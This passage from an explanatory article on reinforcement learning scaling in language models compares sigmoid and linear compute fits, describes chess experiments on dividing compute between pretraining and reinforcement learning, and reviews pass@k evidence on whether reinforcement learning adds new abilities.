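| Longer attempts (up to 32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

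Longer attempts and larger batches both put the midpoint more than four times further out. A developer who compared recipes only in short runs would probably reject them. (Some of the gain from longer attempts presumably comes from the extra inference compute.)

The researchers also ran their own versions of the published recipes for several open-weight models (models anyone can download), including DeepSeek's, Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. The DeepSeek version became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The extrapolations held only for recipes that stayed stable.

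### Two recipes that look alike early on

Suppose two recipes start from the same model, which solves 20% of the test problems. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1. Recipe 2 has a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 20,000 and a steepness of 0.9. These parameters are invented, and the formula gives the following scores:

| GPU-hours | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
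|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 4,000 | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| 8,000 | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| 16,000 | 44.6% | 47.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 78.3% |

Up to 8,000 GPU-hours, the two recipes differ by at most about half a point, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide, but one of them ends up almost 20 points ahead. Testing more often wouldn't help much, because the two curves are almost the same in that range, and only a longer run would show the difference.

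The same formula explains why so many published curves look straight. On a logarithmic compute axis, the sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint, and its slope barely changes nearby. The slope there is about

0.58 × B × (A − R0)

per tenfold increase in compute, which for Recipe 1 is 23 points. Draw a straight line with that slope through the midpoint. Between 3,333 and 30,000 GPU-hours the line rises from 29% to 51%, while the recipe's actual score rises from 30% to 50%. A one-point discrepancy at each end is easy to miss.

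We can also measure only two things from a straight stretch, its height and its slope, but the sigmoid has three unknowns even if we know the starting reward. A high ceiling with a gentle steepness can give the same slope as a low ceiling with a sharp one, so we can't tell from the line which we have. The rising lines that OpenAI and Meta published look as a sigmoid would before it flattens. They are equally compatible with a ceiling just beyond the edge of the chart and one very far away.

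### Ceilings fitted to short runs

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the straight line and the sigmoid against each other. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics plus some coding. Both formulas fitted almost equally well, so the first 200 steps could not show which run would later flatten. They then continued to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened, following the sigmoid.

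These short runs reveal little about where scores will level off. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the mathematics run raised the score from 29.4% to 35.3%, and its fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fitting program allowed. The mixed run reached 36.7% on the same test. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps, so the same scores gave estimates of remaining gain that ranged from about one point to almost 12.

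Shen and colleagues fitted ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter chess models, the one size for which they had enough data to determine the sigmoid.

Some fits look more stable. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a study of theorem proving, the fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when the researchers discarded some of the data. They still consider the true ceiling unobservable and use the fitted one to supplement long runs. That seems right to me, because discarding data tests only whether noise has distorted the fit. If the sigmoid is the wrong formula, the fits to every subset of the data will be wrong in the same way.

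Some runs don't follow a sigmoid. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses a sigmoid to estimate the ceiling for most runs, but for unstable ones it uses the highest score before collapse. That score depends on when training broke down, which better engineering might postpone.

Averaging also makes the curves smoother than those for individual tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026) fits sigmoids to the progress of AI agents that learn from environments over many hours. The fit to the average of 134 tasks is excellent, but single tasks are noisy, and the error shrinks steadily as more tasks are averaged. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also found their average scores more predictable than individual tests. A forecaster interested in one ability should expect larger errors than the published fits suggest.

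Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the shape too. They analysed a simplified model in which reinforcement learning shifts probability towards strategies that work, and proved that both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate the model's progress over a limited range of compute. This explains why both keep fitting well, but it gives no reason to trust either far outside the range of the data.

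### Larger models

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the failure rate, L, on 500 mathematics problems that the models had not trained on, and fitted

log L = E(N) − k(N) × log C

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) is the learning efficiency. If k is 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failure rate by about 21%, so a rate of 50% falls to 40% after one increase and to 32% after two.

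Larger models learned more efficiently, with diminishing returns:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N0 / N)

A model of size N0 has half the maximum efficiency, K_max, and a model of size 3N0 has three quarters of it. When fitted only to models of up to 32 billion parameters, the formula predicted the efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well. Efficiency rose little beyond 32 billion parameters, and at first the 32-billion model performed better than the 72-billion model for the same compute, because each step takes less compute in a smaller model. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, although their scores were lower.

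This formula has no ceiling below 100%, since failures keep shrinking towards zero. The sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues use levels off at about 65% for their 8-billion-parameter model. Both teams report very good fits and successful predictions, but their formulas give very different limits for unlimited compute. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) sensibly treats both formulas as aids to reading results rather than universal laws.

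Tan and colleagues also varied how many times they repeated each training problem, while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Repeating problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 repetitions the models overfitted, meaning they learned the training problems at the expense of performance on new ones. A developer with a limited supply of problems can therefore reuse each one many times before needing more.

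### How many attempts per problem

The recipe itself can also change as the budget grows. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on how to divide a fixed number of attempts:

total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

A budget of 262,144 attempts, with 32 problems per step, allows 1,024 training steps at eight attempts per problem but only 16 steps at 512 attempts per problem.

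The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. Models given more attempts per problem improved more slowly but for longer. On easy problems, the best number levelled off at about 512, and using as many as 2,048 attempts brought no further benefit.

On easy problems, extra attempts mainly help the model get the same problem right every time, while on hard ones they help it find rare successes. For a problem that the model solves once in 200 tries, going from 16 attempts to 512 raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 92%. But very large groups of attempts also use a lot of compute on problems that the model can't solve at all, and the best number of attempts was lower on the hard set.

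Khatri and colleagues saw little difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when they kept the total batch size fixed. The two results are compatible, because 8 to 32 is a narrow range and Khatri's team expected that clearer differences might appear with much larger batches.

The curve for one fixed recipe can flatten early, so extrapolating it will underestimate the results of a developer who moves to better curves by increasing the number of attempts as the budget grows. More attempts eventually stop helping. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained on 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts levelled off at 256, and 512 led to overfitting. They argue that some levelling off is inevitable with a fixed base model and a fixed set of problems, though frontier developers can change both.

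### Applying these results to frontier models

Even the 100,000-GPU-hour run is small by frontier standards. xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs would use that many GPU-hours in half an hour. A month on the whole cluster would be about 1,400 times as much, and no published fit extrapolates nearly that far. The longest extrapolations in these studies cover a two- or threefold increase in compute.

The training problems also cover a narrow range of subjects, and gains on them often don't carry over to other subjects. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely improved coding or science, and that larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that mathematics training raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 14.3% to 33.1% but reduced its score on a tool-use test from 30.9% to 22.7%. The same training raised the AIME score of a Google Gemma model only from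 25.9% to 28.4%, perhaps partly because that model had already been through instruction training. xAI reports training on many more domains, so gains may carry over better in frontier models, but we can't estimate how much better from these experiments.

Khatri and colleagues claim predictability only for held-out problems from the same source as the training problems. This limit is justified because, in some runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

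The ceiling also depends partly on the measure. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so a curve can flatten even while the model keeps getting better at harder tasks. A ceiling below 100% is more informative, but it depends heavily on the test. In the mixed run of Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the same model had fitted ceilings of 90% on an easier mathematics test, 47% on AIME 2024 and 36% on AIME 2025. None of these figures establishes the limit of what reinforcement learning can do for that model, let alone in general.

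Finally, each sigmoid applies to one base model. Llama 4 Scout had a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and surpassed its performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer whose curve is flattening can start again from a better base model, where the old ceiling no longer applies.

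## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

A curve fitted to reinforcement learning on one base model doesn't show how much a better base model would have gained. Tan and colleagues compared base models of several sizes, but they used models Alibaba had already trained, so they could not choose the amount of pretraining text. Varying both stages takes a lot of compute with language models, because every change to pretraining requires a new base model and new reinforcement learning runs. Shen and colleagues made it practical by using chess instead of language.

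### Chess as a stand-in for language

Four tokens describe each chess move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and any special event such as check. The whole vocabulary has 81 tokens, so even small models can learn to play reasonably well.

The training follows the usual stages for a language model. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learn to predict the next token in human chess games from the website Lichess. In supervised fine-tuning, they learn to imitate worked examples based on 33,000 puzzles. Each example lists several possible continuations of the game, which serve as the chain of thought, and ends with the best one. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model makes eight attempts at each of about 62,000 puzzles. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise.

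The main reinforcement learning runs used four of the ten model sizes: 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to each size after several amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of size and pretraining, and ran it for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They kept a few runs with 32 and 410 million parameters out of the analysis and used them to test its predictions. They also removed every pretraining game that passed through a position used in the puzzles, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

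### The joint law

For each combination, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. They then looked for properties of the base model that would predict the height and slope of that line. The result is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the pretraining loss on unseen games, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10^20 FLOP.

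The first part, f(L), is the score the model would have after 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The fitted formula is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

A loss of 0.50 gives a score of 24%, and a loss of 0.45 gives 43%. The same reduction in loss raises the score more when the loss is already low. However, the loss in chess has an estimated floor of 0.412, so under this formula even perfect pretraining would give only 68% at the reference compute.

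The other part, g(N, T), is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute:

g(N, T) = a + b × log10 T + c × log10 N

The researchers refitted the law four times, leaving out a different model size each time, and got values of 0.016 to 0.019 for b and 0.004 to 0.014 for c. Ten times as much pretraining text therefore adds 1.6 to 1.9 points to the slope, while ten times as many parameters adds 0.4 to 1.4. In this law, better pretraining produces both a level shift and a slope change in reinforcement learning.

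The evidence for f is strong within the range tested. Models with lower pretraining loss tend to have higher fitted scores, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10^20. But rank correlation only measures whether two orderings agree, and a strong one is easy to get when the models range from very weak to fairly good, so predicting runs left out of the fit is a better test. Given only N and T, the law predicted the scores of such runs with a typical error of 1.9 points, or 1.0 point when given the measured loss.

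The evidence for g is weaker. The slope has a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, but it also depends on where a run sits on its S-shaped curve, which is shallow at both ends. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models had low slopes because they had few puzzles left to learn. More pretraining text speeds up reinforcement learning only on tests hard enough to leave room for improvement.

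Pretraining seems to raise the ceiling too. Ten runs with the 20-million-parameter model lasted long enough to fit a sigmoid, and their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. Since they were all the same size, a base model's ceiling can rise without adding parameters.

### Splitting one budget

Planning with the law requires knowing how much compute each stage uses. Pretraining takes 6N FLOP per token, as before. Reinforcement learning takes 10N FLOP per token here instead of 8N, because the procedure also runs a frozen reference copy of the model to limit how far the trained model drifts.

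Suppose a developer has a chess model with 200 million parameters and 10^19 FLOP left after fine-tuning. If all of it went to pretraining, the model could train on 8.3 billion tokens. Assume that the model's limited size would then add 0.036 to the loss, its limited data would add 0.022, and the slope would be 4 points. Those three figures are invented, but the formula for f, the loss floor, and the exponent of 0.679 that determines how fast the data term shrinks all come from the chess experiments. Each tenfold change in T changes the slope by 1.7 points, which is within the fitted range.

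Now give reinforcement learning 20% of the budget. That leaves 8 × 10^18 FLOP for pretraining, or 6.7 billion tokens. The data term rises to

0.022 × (8.33 / 6.67)^0.679 ≈ 0.026

so the loss is 0.412 + 0.036 + 0.026 = 0.474, and f(L) is 32.7%. The slope falls slightly, to 3.84 points. Reinforcement learning gets 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a fiftieth of the reference amount, which is 1.70 tenfold steps below it. The predicted score is therefore

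32.7 − 3.84 × 1.70 ≈ 26.2%

The same calculation for other splits gives:

| Share for reinforcement learning | Pretraining tokens | f(L) | Adjustment for actual RL compute | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9 billion | 33.8% | −9.1 | 24.7% |
| 10% | 7.5 billion | 33.4% | −7.8 | 25.6% |
| 20% | 6.7 billion | 32.7% | −6.5 | 26.2% |
| 30% | 5.8 billion | 31.8% | −5.7 | 26.1% |
| 50% | 4.2 billion | 29.2% | −4.5 | 24.7% |
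| 75% | 2.1 billion | 23.0% | −3.3 | 19.7% |

The compute-optimal split gives about 23% of compute to reinforcement learning, but any share between 10% and 30% does almost as well. Shen and colleagues found a similarly flat optimum in their own fit. A developer therefore doesn't need to know the best split precisely, although in this example a 75% share would do much worse.

With a tenth of the budget, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning falls to about 12%. The shortage of data adds 0.105 to the loss instead of 0.022, so additional text is worth much more. The slope is also lower, at about 2.3 points, so reinforcement learning is worth less. Both effects move compute towards reinforcement learning as the budget grows.

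### The measured frontier and the fitted frontier

Shen and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in two ways. One used the measured frontier, which is the best score that actual runs achieved at each level of total compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute used for reinforcement learning on this frontier rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased.

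That rise comes from real runs, but it partly reflects the fixed model size. Once a small model has learned most of what it can from more games, reinforcement learning is the main use left for extra compute. A developer with ten times the budget would normally train a bigger model as well.

The researchers used the fitted joint law to score hypothetical training plans for 13 model sizes, from 20 million to 2 billion parameters, with total budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. For each size, they found the budget at which it first became the best choice. The best share of that budget for reinforcement learning rose only from about 20% to about 28% as model size grew about fourteenfold, from 50 million to 680 million parameters.

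The two frontiers have similar scores where they overlap, but this is a weak test because the law was fitted to the same runs. A harder test is to leave out every run of one model size and predict their scores from the other sizes. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, the only case that required predicting for a model larger than any in the fit. Shen and colleagues expect errors at least that large for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

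An error of 4.8 points is much bigger than the difference between a 10% share and a 30% share in the worked example. If the error affects all splits equally, the best split stays the same. Still, an error this large makes the exact figure of 28% less believable than the rising trend.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may not keep rising as budgets grow. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) worked out the best division of compute for a highly simplified learner with the same three stages. They found that the best share for reinforcement learning does not always rise with the budget, and that it is larger when the worked examples contain more errors.

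Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and their model shows how much the earlier training stages can increase the success rate. The learner must make a series of decisions and gets a reward only if all of them are right. With six decisions and a 60% chance of getting each one right, it earns a reward in 5% of attempts. Raising the chance per decision to 90% increases that to 53%.

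### How reinforcement learning changed the moves

The joint law predicts pass@1. During reinforcement learning, pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger chess models and fell slightly for some, while it improved for the 20-million-parameter model. Shen and colleagues found that additional compute often raised pass@16 more when used for pretraining than for reinforcement learning. The best split of compute therefore depends on how people will use the model. Someone who can check sixteen answers has more reason to use compute for pretraining than someone who needs the first answer to be right.

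In chess, the researchers can also calculate the model's probability for every legal move, which shows in more detail what changed. For a 50-million-parameter model, they averaged these probabilities over 128 sampled chains of thought per puzzle and compared the three most probable moves before and after reinforcement learning.

On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the top three already and became more probable. On harder puzzles, it was more common for a correct move with a probability below 5% to rise into the top three, or for the correct move to stay outside the top three while the most probable wrong move became even more probable.

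Both happened in one of the hardest puzzles. The pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and during 750 steps of reinforcement learning the right move became the most likely. A different wrong move also kept a substantial share of the probability.

These mixed effects help explain how pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays flat. They also count against the idea that reinforcement learning simply makes already likely moves more likely everywhere. Shen and colleagues tested this idea by raising all the earlier probabilities to the same power and rescaling them to add up to one, which favours the likelier moves. The best-fitting power accounted for only about 17% of the change after 750 steps.

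Reinforcement learning makes improbable moves more likely, but this is weaker evidence that it creates new abilities. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in sixteen independent attempts about 48% of the time, so repeated sampling could often have found it without further training.

The chains of thought improved unevenly as well. The models considered more alternatives and chose better among them, but they did not look further ahead and rarely found long winning sequences. If reasoning training on language has the same weakness, short problems will improve sooner than long ones.

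### The same question in language models

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a mathematics corpus, and took 14 versions from different points in the run. They then put each version through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. As in chess, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and versions pretrained on more tokens had a steeper slope.

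This makes it less likely that the chess result is specific to chess. But the experiment used only one model size, so loss fell whenever the token count rose. It therefore can't show whether the slope depends on the amount of pretraining text, the loss or something else that changes with them. The researchers also did not estimate the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for mathematics.

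Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, ran a broader set of experiments on language. They trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, on 10 to 320 billion tokens of general web text. Most of the models then went through mid-training on mathematical text, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The paper calls mid-training "continued pre-training".)

Returns from general pretraining diminished quickly. Average accuracy on simple language tests rose from about 46% to 52% as pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter model increased from 20 to 80 billion tokens, and another 80 billion tokens added less than a point. Reinforcement learning improved the models at every level of pretraining, but pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens hardly improved the final results.

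Mid-training made a bigger difference. Without it, models sometimes scored worse after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone, at least when the score came from sixteen attempts. The gain from reinforcement learning tended to grow with the amount of mathematical text.

These results fit the joint law if T counts only relevant text. In the chess experiments, every pretraining token came from a chess game, so more text always meant more practice at something close to the final task. But most web text has little to do with solving mathematics problems, so a forecaster who puts a frontier model's total token count into the formula for g would probably overestimate its slope.

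Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. Starting with a 1-billion-parameter model and 50 billion tokens of text, they found that adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics greatly increased the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead raised scores both before and after reinforcement learning, but did not increase the gain. The extra text was only a fifth of the original amount, so its content must have mattered more than its quantity.

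They also found that reinforcement learning can work very early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised the 1-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on school-level word problems from about 2% to 18%. Some runs that started this early failed to improve at all, and the researchers report the successful ones. They also trained every run until it stopped improving, so the result doesn't show that starting early is a good use of compute.

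Another possible reason for the flat pass@16 curves in chess is that all the chess models were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they applied it directly to a base model. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Qi and colleagues, who also fine-tuned first, found that pass@16 fell sharply after four passes through the training problems.

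*EvoLM* warns about comparing versions of a model from the middle of a pretraining run. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters as a run ends, and a version from the middle misses this phase. After 40 billion tokens and some fine-tuning, a model from a completed run had a pass@16 of 18% on the easiest MATH problems, while a version from the middle of a longer run had 9%. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their mathematics test by giving each version its own final phase of 5 billion tokens. Bansal and colleagues took their versions directly from a longer run, so their early models may look weaker than models from completed runs on the same amount of text.

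### Small models and repeated sampling

A compute budget for training leaves out the cost of using the model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla formula to cover repeated attempts. Their version adds a term that shrinks as the number of attempts, k, grows:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^c

L is now a loss based on the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training compute is still 6ND, and k attempts use 2Nk of compute for each token position, so a smaller model can make more attempts within a fixed inference budget.

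Roberts and colleagues fitted this formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In one comparison, each model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token position. The inference budget was enough for about 27 attempts by a 37-million-parameter model or about two by a 455-million-parameter model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small model succeeded 49.9% of the time and the larger one 27.3%. The small model had trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the larger one.

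The small models also scored higher on the other seven tasks, though some scores were too low to mean much, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of science questions. The method also assumes there is a way to recognise the correct answer among the attempts. It works best for problems that suit reasoning training.

On the fitted frontier for chess, by contrast, the best amount of pretraining text did not depart systematically from the Chinchilla-style optimum for chess. The two results are compatible because Shen and colleagues optimised pass@1 and did not count inference compute. *EvoLM* is harder to reconcile with the chess result, because its comparison also left out inference compute and yet the smaller model, trained on more text, did better. At equal pretraining compute, a 1-billion-parameter model with 320 tokens per parameter scored 20.1% on mathematics after reinforcement learning,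 while a 4-billion-parameter model with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 scored 15.7%.

When Qi and colleagues doubled that second model's pretraining to 160 billion tokens, its score after reinforcement learning jumped to 27.8%, while a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same amount of text scored 17.5%. A smooth scaling law would not predict an increase this abrupt. The jump could reflect a real threshold or ordinary variation between runs.

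Nobody knows how much of the preference for small models remains after reasoning training. Roberts and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened it without removing it, but they did not test reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but not pass@16, extra attempts become less useful, which favours larger models. But reinforcement learning also requires millions of attempts during training, and a smaller model generates them with less compute.

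### Applying the law to frontier models

The chess experiments used at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP for pretraining. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 9,000 times as much. For the law to hold at frontier scale, either the score would have to keep rising linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, or there would have to be enough data to fit a full sigmoid instead of a straight line.

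The percentages are especially unlikely to carry over to language models, because they depend on how quickly loss falls with more data. The data exponent, which describes that rate, is 0.679 in chess and 0.28 in the published Chinchilla fit for language. Changing only the exponent to 0.28 in the worked example raises the best share for reinforcement learning from 23% to about 46%. A real language model would differ in other ways too, so 46% is no better a forecast than 23%.

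Pretraining loss would also have to remain a good measure of a base model's usefulness. In the chess experiments, every model predicted the same kind of games, but frontier developers change their mix of training text between generations. The results on mid-training suggest that two models with the same average loss could respond very differently to reinforcement learning.

Frontier developers also adjust their reinforcement learning recipes. Shen and colleagues used eight attempts per puzzle throughout, but Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget. A developer who adjusts the recipe as compute grows should get more from reinforcement learning than the chess law predicts, and would probably give it a larger share of compute.

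Hardware may have the opposite effect. The law is stated in FLOP, but developers pay for chips by the hour, and the same number of operations can take different amounts of time in the two stages. If reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, its best share of spending will be larger than its best share of FLOP, but its higher cost per FLOP will also be a reason to do less of it.

Chess puzzles also have exact answers, and the models needed little knowledge of the world to solve them. Shen and colleagues therefore present their numbers as describing how the stages interact in a controlled setting, not as predictions for language models. Testing the law on frontier models would require consistent measurements of pretraining loss, token count and reinforcement learning compute for several models. The launch announcements from OpenAI, xAI and Meta do not include these.

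## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to solve problems that it already solves occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether it can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. This matters to forecasters because if reinforcement learning only makes occasional successes more regular, the base model limits the gains, and raising that limit takes better pretraining. Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning elicits latent abilities suggests such a limit.

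Researchers look for the limit of a base model's abilities by giving it many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@16 of about 28% and a pass@128 of about 92%. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 from 2% to 60%, pass@128 rises only from 92% to about 100%. If the base model never solves the problem, raising pass@1 to 60% takes pass@128 from 0% to about 100%. Pass@1 ends at 60% in both cases, so the difference shows up only at large k.

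### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison for several open-weight models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics tests, ranging from school-level word problems to AIME 2024. They also tested coding models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with images.

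The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Another trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

The trained models fell behind because training left more problems with a success rate of zero, even though it also raised the number with a success rate near 100%. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

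Large values of k also give a model many chances to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with a success rate below 5%. On the school-level test, they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME the counts were five of six and four of six, after they set aside one ambiguous case. Lucky guesses occur, but they don't seem to help the base model more than the trained one. The coding tests, which are very hard to pass by luck, showed the same pattern.

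A second argument in the paper is weaker. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems and measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. Averaged over tokens, they were about as probable as the base model's own more typical answers, and the team takes this as evidence that the base model already contained them. But the average can hide a very improbable step that the answer depends on. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million adds only 0.014 nats to the average negative log-probability per token, yet the base model would almost never write that answer.

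Even if the ceiling is real, these models were far below it. Yue and colleagues trained one base model with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, and each time the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A developer could therefore gain a great deal just by making the model more reliable. The ceiling also isn't fixed, because pass@k keeps rising with k. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a solution.

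They found no such ceiling for distillation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought scored well above its base model at every value of k tested. Small models can evidently acquire abilities that their base models lack if they have a stronger model to imitate.

### Combining skills

A model might also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. To illustrate, suppose f reverses a string and g doubles every letter. Then f turns "cat" into "tac", and g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". The model first learned the individual functions by next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught it to handle pairs it had never seen and chains of three or more.

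The ability to combine functions carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these results. But the training problems had to involve combining functions. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on single functions, the model got better at those but still failed to combine them.

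When a task has many steps, forecasters can't easily distinguish greater reliability from new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so training that rewards only completed tasks would have almost no successes to reward. But the model completes a five-step task 3% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If training on short tasks raises its success rate per step to 95%, and that rate holds on longer tasks, it will complete the 20-step task 36% of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but the chance of completing the long task at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) has risen from about 0.01% to nearly 100%.

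Whether skills carry over in this way depends on the training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics experiments, models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but still failed problems that needed both. Single-skill training also failed in the string experiments. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, so a developer loses little by using combined tasks.

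The results of *Select and Improve* (2026) are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues. The model had to solve problems that chain together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had first imitated worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part. A possible but unproven reason for the different results is that Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two parts, while *Select and Improve* started with longer ones. If a model completes each part and passes on the result correctly half the time, it succeeds on 25% of two-part chains but only about 3% of five-part chains.

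What a model learns from reinforcement learning also depends on how the skills in a task fit together. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and solutions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. Expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), remained difficult, which an average score would not show.

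### From no successes to nearly all

Sudden success on a problem that the base model never solves would be the clearest evidence of a new ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building machines that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen either during pretraining. In one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts.

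Rewarding only complete solutions failed because the model produced none. The researchers next gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress soon stalled with almost no complete solutions, but this training gave the model a better starting point. The researchers then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family of problems.

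The starting success rate may not have been exactly zero, since no successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles is compatible with an average rate of up to about 0.02%. Those 450 steps also included about 346,000 attempts, which gave the model far more chances to find a solution than the pass@128 test did. Still, training without partial credit failed from the same starting point. The result is a counterexample to the idea that pass@128 on the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

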